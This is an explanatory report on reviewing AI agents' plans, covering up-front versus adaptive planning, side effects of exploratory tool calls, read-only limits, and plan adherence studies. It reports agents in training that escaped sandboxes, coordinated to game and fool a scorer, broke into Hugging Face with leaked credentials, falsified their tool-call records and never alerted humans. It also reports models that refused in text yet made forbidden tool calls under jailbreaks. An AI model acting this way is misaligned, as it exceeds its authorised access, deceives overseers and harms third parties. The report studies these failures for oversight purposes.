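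Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the complete plans for solvable tasks also contained an impossible action. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, and lowered the success rate of three of the four models. Across both kinds of agent, the models identified an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, so a reviewer cannot assume a task is possible just because the model produced a complete plan.

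On websites, planning fully in advance worked almost as well as deciding step by step. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 812 tasks in WebArena, a collection of working websites built for experiments. It completed 38.41% of them step by step and 36.29% with a full plan. The full-plan agent still looked at the current page before choosing each click, using the plan in its prompt as a guide, so approving the plan would not have determined which buttons it pressed.

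### Where the plan has to grow

The results reverse in deep research, where an agent gathers evidence from many sources to answer a difficult question. In *DAGent*, Liu, Sun and Tan (2026) built a system that plans one batch of sub-questions at a time. Each worker returns an answer, its confidence and a list of uncertainties. The planner marks each sub-question as successful, uncertain or not found, then decides what to ask next.

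A version that wrote a full plan and then patched it was less accurate than this system and used more tokens and tool calls. Planning in full had saved text on the database questions because most of the planned steps were needed. In research, the first few results may show that some lines of inquiry in an early plan are pointless.

Other studies of research agents also found that revising the plan during the work helps. In *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), a planner that could revise its plan after seeing search results did better on all three benchmarks than one that planned once. *DRBench* (2025), which tests research for businesses, compared several planning methods. Adapting the plan along the way produced the largest improvements in report quality and in how many of the important findings the agent recovered.

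Planning ahead can also cause more failed actions, even when the agent eventually succeeds. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents look for a coin in a nine-room building without a map. Some agents guessed how the rooms were connected and planned the entire route. Others planned only as far as they had seen. On routes of five or six moves, both kinds always found the coin, but the agents that guessed averaged 4.24 failed attempts, compared with 0.07 for the cautious ones. The agents that guessed also made fewer calls to the model, averaging 5.24 instead of 6.62.

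A failed attempt in this game means trying to walk through a wall, which does no damage. Huang and colleagues recommend planning on assumptions when reliable background knowledge is available and failures are easy to undo, as with a wrong click on a familiar website. For something like a laboratory procedure, they think the extra calls are probably worth making.

Guesses also make a plan harder to review, because a reviewer who reads "go east to room 2" cannot tell from those words whether the agent has seen a door there. More than half of the full routes relied on a connection that the agent had not seen. In a related test, models wrote a formal description of the building for a conventional planning program to solve. When the researchers gave the models statistics (for example, room 2 is east of room 1 in 86% of buildings), the models tended to write the likely connections into the description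 as facts.

### How often to replan

If the plan has to change, the agent could reconsider it after every result. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, argue that it should do so only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The benefit is

A_plan = E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

where V is the total future reward the agent can expect if it follows a given plan. The cost is

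C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first two terms are the text and time that planning uses. The third is the harm from changing direction too often, for instance by abandoning a goal halfway and then returning to it. An old plan tends to lose value as the situation changes, so replanning becomes more worthwhile as time passes and after surprises.

Paglieri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B plan at different intervals in a maze and in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In each, planning at an intermediate frequency worked better than planning before every action or never planning. In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, a smaller Llama model in a simple grid world had a success rate 14.96% lower when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. Training may explain the difference, because the PilotRL agent had learned to work with a new plan at each step, while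 Llama-3.3-70B had no special training for either game.

Frequent replanning can also make success less repeatable. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of 158 difficult web tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once when it replanned at every step and 5.7% with a fixed plan. But on the tasks it could solve, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with replanning and 53% with a fixed plan. GPT-4.1-mini did equally well either way.

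In *As Expected?*, the agent writes up to five actions with their expected results. As soon as a result doesn't match, the harness discards the remaining actions and the agent replans. The harness also discards any actions after a search for information, unless they are searches too, because the agent wrote them without knowing what the search would find. The table gives average scores out of 100 and, in brackets, token use relative to working one action at a time.

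| Environment | One action at a time | Up to five, unchecked | Up to five, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.81 (1.00) | 83.58 (0.57) | 88.56 (0.65) |
| ScienceWorld | 89.37 (1.00) | 82.56 (0.41) | 88.87 (0.69) |
| EB-Habitat | 66.94 (1.00) | 56.56 (0.38) | 67.77 (0.71) |

Checking after each action recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by planning ahead and kept much of the efficiency gain. In one ScienceWorld run, an agent tried to put a glass cup in an oven and failed because the oven was closed. The unchecked agent continued its plan and switched on the empty oven. The checked agent stopped and replanned. Zhu and colleagues note that because the check happens after the action, it cannot undo an irreversible action.

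### Which plans people can still review

People can usefully review a complete plan when the agent already has the facts it needs, its tools behave predictably and the request largely determines the steps, as when it produces a sales report from a familiar database. Fixing the steps early also makes it harder for text the agent reads later to add new ones. The reviewer still needs to know what happens after a failure. The agents tested by Otani and colleagues wrote new steps without asking anyone, so someone who approved the first plan would not have reviewed its replacement unless the harness paused for a second review.

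This kind of review isn't possible when an agent is finding a fault, researching an open question or using an unfamiliar website, because the results of earlier steps determine which later steps make sense. A person can still approve the goal, the tools and the limits on their use before the work begins. Having people write the plan may also help. After Paglieri and colleagues trained agents with reinforcement learning, the agents could follow human-written plans in Crafter and collect diamonds, which they had not managed on their own.

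Between these cases, a reviewer can approve a short batch of actions and their expected results, provided the harness stops the agent at the first result that doesn't match. This limits how far the agent can follow an outdated plan, but the action that produced that result will already have happened.

In many tasks, as in the checkout repair, an agent can also investigate first and plan afterwards. A review of that plan comes before any harm only if the agent's earlier reading, querying and testing changed nothing that mattered.

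## Can a model use tools to think without changing anything?

Agents often search, read and run tests before they propose a fix. Karnofsky's tool AI could have made only queries known to be safe, but it is not always obvious which tool calls are safe.

### Acting in order to think

People also act in order to think. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) studied players of the video game Tetris. They distinguished pragmatic actions, which mainly bring a person physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which mainly improve the person's thinking. An epistemic action may reduce how much the person has to remember, how many mental steps a problem takes or the chance of a mistake.

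For example, before dropping a shape from high up, players sometimes moved it to the side wall and back. This brought them no closer to filling a row, but it let them check the column by counting squares from the wall. They did it before about 1% of drops. The average drop was from 13 to 16 squares up, depending on the players' skill, but drops after a trip to the wall averaged 19 or 20 squares, a height from which it is easier to misjudge the column.

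A planner that represents only the physical world would treat the trip to the wall as a waste of time, because the shape ends up in the column where it started. Kirsh and Maglio therefore suggested that planners represent each state as a pair. If *w* is the state of the world and *k* is what the agent knows, an action has the effect

(w, k) → (w′, k′)

Planning changes nothing outside the planner only if the world is the same afterwards (w′ = w). An agent takes an epistemic action to change what it knows (k′), but the action may also change the world. Some of Kirsh and Maglio's examples do, such as leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder.

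These actions work so well in Tetris because each key has one known effect, nothing is hidden, and nobody else can alter the result. An agent with a command line can't count on any of this. It may not know what a command will do, and other people or agents may depend on the same system.

### Sorting tool calls by purpose and effect

The table groups tool calls by what the agent is trying to do and what happens as a result, with an example of each combination.

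| Purpose | No effect | Reversible effect | Irreversible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn | Read a file in an isolated copy of a system | Add a temporary table to a database to analyse some records | Search the web for a named patient's symptoms |
| To achieve | Turn on a setting that is already on | Change a setting after noting its old value | Email a customer |

Almost every tool call uses some electricity and leaves a log entry, so "no effect" here means no effect that anyone outside would have reason to care about. Everything in the last two columns is a state-changing action.

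An action can be intended partly to gain information and partly to get something done. Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argued that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that the distinction itself is problematic. For example, an agent that edits a program and runs it may be fixing a bug and testing a guess about its cause at the same time.

A tool call's effect is a better basis than the agent's purpose for deciding whether to allow it. The harness cannot observe purpose directly, and a harmless purpose does not undo damage. But in several common cases, the effect is also hard to judge from the text of the call.

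A web search can disclose private data even if it changes no records. If a doctor asks an agent about a patient's unusual symptoms and the agent includes the patient's name in a search, the search company receives the name and symptoms, and the agent cannot take them back. Removing the name may not hide the patient's identity if the combination of symptoms is rare.

In the checkout example, the agent ran its load test on a copy. The same test on the live shop could slow down real orders. The shop would recover when the test ended, but some customers would already have gone elsewhere.

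Programmers run tests to learn whether their software works, but those tests often create and delete database records. This does no harm in a disposable database, but in the company's main database the tests could mix invented orders with real ones or empty a table. A backup would restore most of the lost data, but not orders placed since the backup was made. The command can be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to know which database the tests will use.

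Running code that only computes a number is the closest case to pure thought. If the program runs on an isolated computer and the harness then discards its files, it changes nothing that matters. That may no longer be true if the program first has to download other software, because the agent then needs a connection to something outside that computer.

An agent that tries to delete a file to find out whether it has permission will lose the file if it does. A failed attempt is usually harmless, but it can still leave something behind. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had a spreadsheet task that relied on documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI later found that the agent had tried to get around the restriction through an internal service for installing software. The attempt failed but left a file on the service.

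### The Hugging Face break-in

Within days, other agents in training were leaving notes on the same service. OpenAI found that agents often wrote such notes as external memory or to test a system. Writing a note for either purpose is an epistemic action in Kirsh and Maglio's sense. When other agents came across the notes, some inferred that they were not alone and began using the service to communicate.

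OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy use by agents made the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

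METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of what followed. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a test program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure the full extent of their abilities.

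OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on the rebuilt service. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI had not implemented that check, yet the agents spent days trying to learn about it and then fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to give the others information about the scorer.

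This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and it shared them on the message board. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

Agents ran their own code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process users' datasets, took credentials for other systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace its credentials, but it could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already seen the data.

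#### What the agents wanted

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, 89 sought task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 sought credentials or infrastructure that the group could share. An agent could have several motives, but for around 60% of agents the main one was to learn about the scorer or get access to its code.

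OpenAI describes attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks stealing answers mattered less than understanding the scorer, though it found the two motives hard to separate. In either case, the agents were mainly looking for information, and they had to break into another company's systems to get it. They also meant to use what they learned to cheat, so gaining knowledge was never their only purpose.

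The figures on motives are approximate because METR used AI agents to classify the transcripts and did not have time to check the results in detail. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, although about 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model.

Kirsh and Maglio compare epistemic actions to shopping around for a camera, where it makes sense to visit another shop as long as the expected saving covers the cost of the trip. Similar reasoning may help explain why the search went so far. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had little to lose by looking further, and the harm to Hugging Face did not affect its score. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

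Two agents recognized that the attack was out of scope, so misunderstanding the task does not explain it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." After acknowledging the same limit, the other wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One decided not to take part. Another realised that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and chose not to, but it kept investigating with credentials it had no right to use, treating unauthorised reading as acceptable. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

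Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own tool calls so they would be scored as having followed the rules. At least 96 transcripts contain such false results. All the ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

#### OpenAI's response

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, after agents had broken into more of its own systems. It connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

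OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and noted that the agents had not improved their scores. It stopped the evaluation and locked away the research model. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also paused some aspects of training. OpenAI is also restricting network access and extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to all work in which a model has tools. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate already knowing what had happened.

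Preliminary experiments suggest that the setup matters too. With the harness and instructions from OpenAI's coding product, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task was less than 1% of what it was in the research setup. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar called OpenAI's answers insufficient and objected that the company had not released the agents' logs.

### Training agents to stay within bounds

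Training can teach agents to explore where they should not. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site. The site gave the agent no way to set the time, so it searched its surroundings, found a way to take control of the computer and changed the time itself. It earned a reward, which can make such behaviour more common. OpenAI found that agents probed beyond their limits more and more often during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

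The company is now adding training on the risks of unauthorised access, and plans to test models throughout their development, including those it uses only internally. Good test results may not be conclusive, though. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models are learning to recognise when they are being evaluated, which makes it hard to work out how they would behave in ordinary use. A low rate of misbehaviour per agent is also less reassuring when many agents run at once. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found a method of extracting data that hundreds of agents then used.

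### What read-only mode can guarantee

One response to these risks is to let an agent read but not write until someone has approved its plan. This limit is strongest when the system that holds the data enforces it. If the agent's database account has no permission to change records, the agent cannot change them through that account, whatever its reasoning or purpose. Telling the model not to change anything is much weaker, since agents can knowingly exceed their instructions, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

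Even the strong version depends on the software that enforces it. OpenAI had given its agents a shared reader account for the service that supplied software. In June, agents found a flaw that let them turn the account's limited access into administrator access. Chan told Axios that tighter sandboxes help but do not solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to build a secure sandbox for something much smarter than its builders.

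Read-only access also covers only the data it protects. It does not stop an agent from:

- sending private information out in a search query or web address
- slowing a system down with too many requests
- triggering a change by opening a link, such as one that cancels a subscription
- reading something confidential
- finding a password that gives it write access somewhere else.

A request to read can even carry a message. OpenAI's software service recorded some of the names that agents requested, and other agents could read those names.

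An agent can come much closer to thinking without side effects if it works on a disposable copy of the system, with no confidential data and no connection to anything else. It can then write files, run tests and break things, because nobody depends on the copy. However, it can learn only what the copy contains. A copy of the online shop may show how the checkout handles simulated customers, but not why real payments are failing today. To find that out, the agent needs access to the live system, so someone has to decide before it starts what it may read, where it may send requests and how much load it may create.

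## Do agents carry out the plans they state?

A person who approves an agent's plan relies on the agent to follow it, but most harnesses don't enforce this. The plan is only part of the text the model reads before each action, along with the files, error messages and reasoning that have built up since.

Researchers have tested how well agents follow plans that people give them, plans they write themselves, and decisions they state immediately before acting. Agents nearly always carry out a decision they have just stated. They follow longer plans much less reliably, although departing from a plan sometimes improves the result.

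### Plans that people write

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model repair faults in software. Its standard instructions give the model a plan with four phases:

1. Navigate: find and read the files relevant to the fault.
2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the fault.
3. Patch: edit the program to fix the fault.
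4. Validate: run that test again, and write new ones, to check the patch.

The researchers analysed 21,120 trajectories from four models, most of them on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model with the standard plan, with no plan, and with six variations of the standard plan that removed, added, reordered or repeated phases.

A program labelled each action with its phase, so that every trajectory became a sequence of phases. Liu and colleagues scored these sequences from 0 to 1 on three measures. Plan phase compliance (PPC) falls when the agent skips a phase, plan order compliance (POC) falls when phases are missing or out of order, and plan phase fidelity (PPF) falls when the agent adds phases of its own:

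PPC = planned phases that appear ÷ all planned phases

POC = largest number of planned phases that first appear in the right order ÷ all planned phases

PPF = all planned phases ÷ (all planned phases + other phases that appear)

The overall score is their geometric mean, so a low score on any measure pulls down the total:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

In one trajectory, the agent began by writing a test to reproduce the fault, then first navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. All four phases appear, so PPC is 1. Reproduction, patching and validation are in the right order but navigation comes too late, so POC is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, PPF is 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or 0.91, even though the agent did not fix the fault.

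Another agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it. It skipped two of the four phases, so PPC and POC are both 0.5 and the overall score is 0.63. Suppose a third agent completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention. PPF is then 4/5 and the overall score is 0.93. Running those tests is good practice, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the agent did anything wrong.

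The table gives the average overall scores with the standard plan.

| Model | Score when it fixed the fault | Score when it did not | Faults fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small nearly always completed the four phases in order and lost marks mainly for adding others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no phases but often left some out. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction when the fault was easy and to follow the plan more closely when it was hard. This may be why it is the only model with a lower average score in its successful runs than in its unsuccessful ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 scored significantly higher in successful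 runs.

#### Following a plan or following a habit

A high score does not show that the agent was following instructions. When given no plan, Devstral-small still navigated the code, reproduced the problem, patched it and validated the fix in most runs, probably because it had learned this routine in training. When the researchers told it to patch the program before writing the reproduction test, it often wrote the test first. An agent that seems to follow a familiar plan closely may therefore ignore an unfamiliar one.

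All four models fixed fewer faults without the standard plan. The drop was largest for the DeepSeek models, even though they had not followed the plan especially well. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can keep an agent's reasoning focused even when the agent doesn't follow it properly.

A poor plan was worse than no plan. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did with no plan, and fixed notably fewer faults. The models may have treated the missing phase as a sign to skip it. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases with this plan, and repeated format errors ended many of its runs.

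Following a good plan can also cause a model to fail. Even after repeated runs to rule out chance, there were between 4 and 16 faults that each model fixed only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test and then keep changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers caution that the model may have seen the solution in training.

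Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models. Liu and colleagues found that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. But the reminders improved compliance with the plan only for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek-R1's average score in unsuccessful runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Better compliance therefore cannot fully explain the higher success rates.

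On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of faults, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents spent more of their effort navigating and patching repeatedly, often without reaching validation. This comparison covers only 31 faults, so it is weak evidence about hard tasks in general. If the pattern holds, an approved plan is a less reliable guide to what an agent will do on harder tasks, where a reviewer would most want to know.

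### Plans that agents write themselves

An agent might be expected to follow its own plan more closely than someone else's. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 under three conditions:

- No plan: the model works step by step, as in ReAct.
- Unenforced plan: the model chooses a type of plan and writes one, then works step by step with the plan in its context.
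- Enforced plan: the model chooses a type of plan, and the harness runs a program designed to carry out plans of that type.

The model could choose a fixed plan, a plan it revises after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, or several alternative plans to try.

For the unenforced plans, a program checked whether the agent's actions matched all the planned steps in order. It ignored steps that were not actions and allowed extra actions between the planned ones. In one example from ALFWorld, the game of household tasks, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent tried two countertops before it found the mug, but this did not count against it.

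The table shows the percentage of trajectories in which the agent kept to its whole plan. Each range runs from the lowest percentage among the three models to the highest.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
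| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

WebArena was the only benchmark on which any model kept to its plan more than half the time. Models are bound to follow longer plans somewhat less often, because one missed step is enough to break a plan. The decline was particularly steep on ALFWorld, where models departed from almost every plan of eight or more steps. Hierarchies of subgoals were especially likely to break there, staying intact in only 0.8% to 11.4% of cases.

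These figures probably overstate how often agents go wrong, because a planned step can become unnecessary, for instance if the agent finds an object before it starts the planned search. People also find it hard to judge whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two annotators read the same 100 ALFWorld trajectories and agreed on 71. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The program's labels matched each annotator's about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

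The harness may also have contributed. By default, it did not pass earlier reasoning back to the model, the same omission that lowered M2's scores. An agent that can read its plan but not the reasoning behind it may depart from the plan more easily.

#### What enforcement adds

Oota and colleagues report that enforcement raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92. The results for other designs help explain that increase.

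| How DeepSeek-V4 worked | ALFWorld success rate |
|---|---|
| Step by step, no plan | 0.44 |
| Its own plan, unenforced | 0.48 |
| Three step-by-step attempts, with a judge choosing one | 0.53 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 0.56 |
| Plan revised after each step, enforced | 0.63 |
| Type of plan chosen by the model, enforced | 0.72 |
| Hierarchy of subgoals, enforced | 0.84 |
| Several alternative plans, with a judge choosing the result | 0.92 |

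Making the agent follow a fixed plan raised the success rate only to 0.56. This design is the closest match to carrying out a plan that a reviewer approved. The design that reached 0.92 carried out three or four alternative plans, restarting the game before each one, and another model judged which attempt was best. Three ordinary attempts with the same kind of judge reached only 0.53, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. But most real systems cannot be reset after each attempt, as this design requires.

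On SWE-bench Verified, the best enforced design raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 0.36 to 0.44. The model reached 0.38 with no plan. The experiment is better evidence that a suitable control program helps than that following a plan is valuable in itself.

Enforcing a plan does not guarantee that the agent finishes it either. On SWE-bench Verified, the fixed-plan program completed about 30% of DeepSeek-V4's planned steps before the agent reached its action limit, and it completed the entire plan in only 1% of tasks. A reviewer who approved a plan ending in a thorough check might therefore receive work that stopped before the check.

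The quality of a plan was also a poor predictor of success. A separate model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek-V4's unenforced plans averaged 2.84, as high as any type of plan it wrote, yet it succeeded in fewer than half of those tasks. In every design, the correlation between a plan's grade and task success was at most 0.19. A human expert might grade plans better, but this result is a reason not to approve a plan just because it looks sensible.

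### Decisions stated just before an action

Much less can go wrong when an action immediately follows a decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the step from decision to action in agents that played Texas Hold'em poker against each other. Poker suits this measurement because each decision is one of a few named moves, and a program can estimate a hand's chance of winning.

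Some agents had to reason, state their decision on a labelled line, and then give their move in a form the game could execute. The stated decision differed from the move in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Wang also tried to recover the decisions from the reasoning with a program that looked for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". The method could not be used for DeepSeek-Reasoner, which puts its reasoning in a separate field. For Claude and Gemini, it gave apparent mismatch rates of 26.4% and 22.0%. These rates were inflated because the reasoning often mentioned several moves before settling on one, and the program frequently picked the wrong one. A monitor that infers an agent's decision from free text could therefore raise many false alarms, which a labelled decision would avoid.

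The low mismatch rates do not show that an agent will still do at step 20 what it decided at step 1, because each decision came just before the move in the same response, with no new observation in between to distract the agent or change its decision. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rate also leaves out many moves, since only 62% of its responses gave a labelled decision.

#### Errors before the decision

Most of the problems arose earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. Wang found them by having agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule for choosing a move, and their decision. Pot odds are the cost of staying in the hand divided by the size of the pot after paying it. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

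In one hand, Claude estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167. The rule required a raise because the chance of winning was above 0.217. Claude had just written out the rule correctly, but it decided to call because it thought the hand was only marginally strong, and then it called. Comparing its decision with its move would not reveal that it had broken the rule, because the two matched.

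Claude's decisions matched a reference program in 62.1% of cases. Wang could trace the cause of 653 of the mismatches:

- 37.8% came from a poor estimate of the chance of winning
- 33.4% came from misapplying the rule
- 28.8% were close calls.

When Claude misapplied the rule, it chose a more cautious move than the rule required in 99.5% of cases. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved these errors, from 13.9% of all decisions to 6.8%, so Claude could have applied the rule more often than it did. Only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's mismatches were more cautious than the rule required.

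Other researchers call this kind of failure a knowing-doing gap. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) identifies it as the main source of error for every strong system it tested, and finds that it has more than one cause. One model read the situation in ALFWorld games almost perfectly. Giving it extra facts did not help much, but telling it the next subgoal raised its score by 16 percentage points. Here, the model had the facts but had trouble working out what to do next.

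Reasoning can narrow the gap between what a model judges necessary and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed a tool with whether they called one. On tasks that always needed a tool, a version of Qwen3 that did not reason often recognised the need but made no call. This was 42.6 percentage points more common than the reverse, calling a tool without recognising the need. For the reasoning version, the difference was 2.0 points. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), replacing an agent's reasoning with text written for a different situation often changed its next action.

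### When an agent refuses and acts anyway

A mismatch between an agent's words and actions matters most when the agent says it refuses a request but carries it out anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools containing confidential information, such as patients' records and passwords. They then asked for information the models should not access, often using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

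The researchers looked for runs in which the model's text was safe but its tool calls were not. They counted the text as safe if the final reply contained a refusal and revealed none of the personal data, and the tool calls as safe if the model never attempted a forbidden call.

Some runs included an instruction to check that each tool call was authorised and to decline requests that seemed to break privacy rules. Even with this instruction, every model produced at least one of these contradictory runs, and together they produced 219, about 5% of the total. The share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the safety instruction and 79.3% for GPT-5.2 when the instructions encouraged it to use tools.

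These cases are harder to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which came after the tool calls. A model might look up a record, realise that it is confidential and decline to pass it on. That is better than revealing the record, and it isn't a broken promise, because the model refused only after making the call. But the model has still read something it should not have, and a real query might already have sent private details to another company.

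Two follow-ups found the same problem in open-weight models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used harmful requests without jailbreaks and found that 33.6% of the models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The refusal again came after the call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that safety instructions reduced the mismatch in every model tested but did not eliminate it.

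In one run, Claude contradicted its own conclusion before it acted. A prompt told it to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policies. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a manipulation attempt and concluded that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to use the tools anyway and let their access controls determine what was allowed. It tried to read four secrets, including a database password, but the harness blocked the calls.

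Claude acted on its last stated decision, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. As in the poker hand, the decision did not follow from the reasoning before it. Nearly all the poker errors were cautious, but Claude's error here led to a forbidden action. If a model errs on the side of caution in one setting, that is not good evidence that it will do so in another.

### When is it right to depart from a plan?

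The agent that repaired the online shop's checkout was right to abandon its first idea, because the log showed payments were fast. Suppose the owner had approved a full plan: read the log, test a shorter payment wait on a copy of the shop, make the change on the live shop, and read the log again. For the phase score, these steps count as investigating, testing, changing and checking. The table shows the results of two of the measures for four ways the run might go.

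| What the agent does | Good judgement? | Phase score (PC) | All planned steps in order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees that payments are fast, then tests and changes the database limit instead | Yes | 1.00 | No |
| Changes the live shop without testing | No | 0.83 | No |
| Follows the plan, but tests with only one simulated customer | No | 1.00 | Yes |
| Follows the plan even though the log shows that payments are fast | No | 1.00 | Yes |

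The phase score allows the sensible change and penalises the missing test. But it records only the kind of action the agent took, so a useless test also gets full marks. Matching individual steps is stricter, but it gives the sensible change and the reckless one the same score. Neither measure detects an agent that follows a plan after learning that the plan is wrong. In all four cases, the agent could also state each command accurately just before running it, and comparing its decisions with its actions would then show no mismatch.

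To tell these cases apart, a reviewer needs to know what the agent learned after writing the plan. A departure is easier to defend if it follows an observation that undermines the old plan and the agent states the new plan before acting on it. Oota and colleagues partly allow for this in a separate measure, where they tell a judge to use the latest plan whenever an agent has explicitly revised it. This avoids penalising an agent for dropping a step that no longer makes sense.

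However, an agent could score perfectly on a measure of plan adherence by rewriting its plan before every action. In the ALFWorld experiment, agents that could revise their plans after each step completed 100% of their planned steps, but DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in only 63% of those tasks. When the plan keeps changing, a reviewer can learn little from perfect adherence about whether the agent did what they originally approved.

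Liu and colleagues recommend using plan compliance as a signal rather than maximising it, because strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". Training that simply rewarded their compliance score could teach an agent to run a meaningless test just so its record showed a testing phase.

It also matters whether the agent has departed from a suggested method or crossed a limit. The shop's owner probably doesn't mind which setting the agent changes, as long as the checkout gets faster. But a rule against changing the live shop before testing protects the owner if the agent's judgement is wrong. If the agent thinks the rule is a mistake, it can ask the owner. An agent with an impossible task may be justified in trying a new method, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack still had no permission to break into another company's systems.

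## How predictable are agents that revise their plans as they go?

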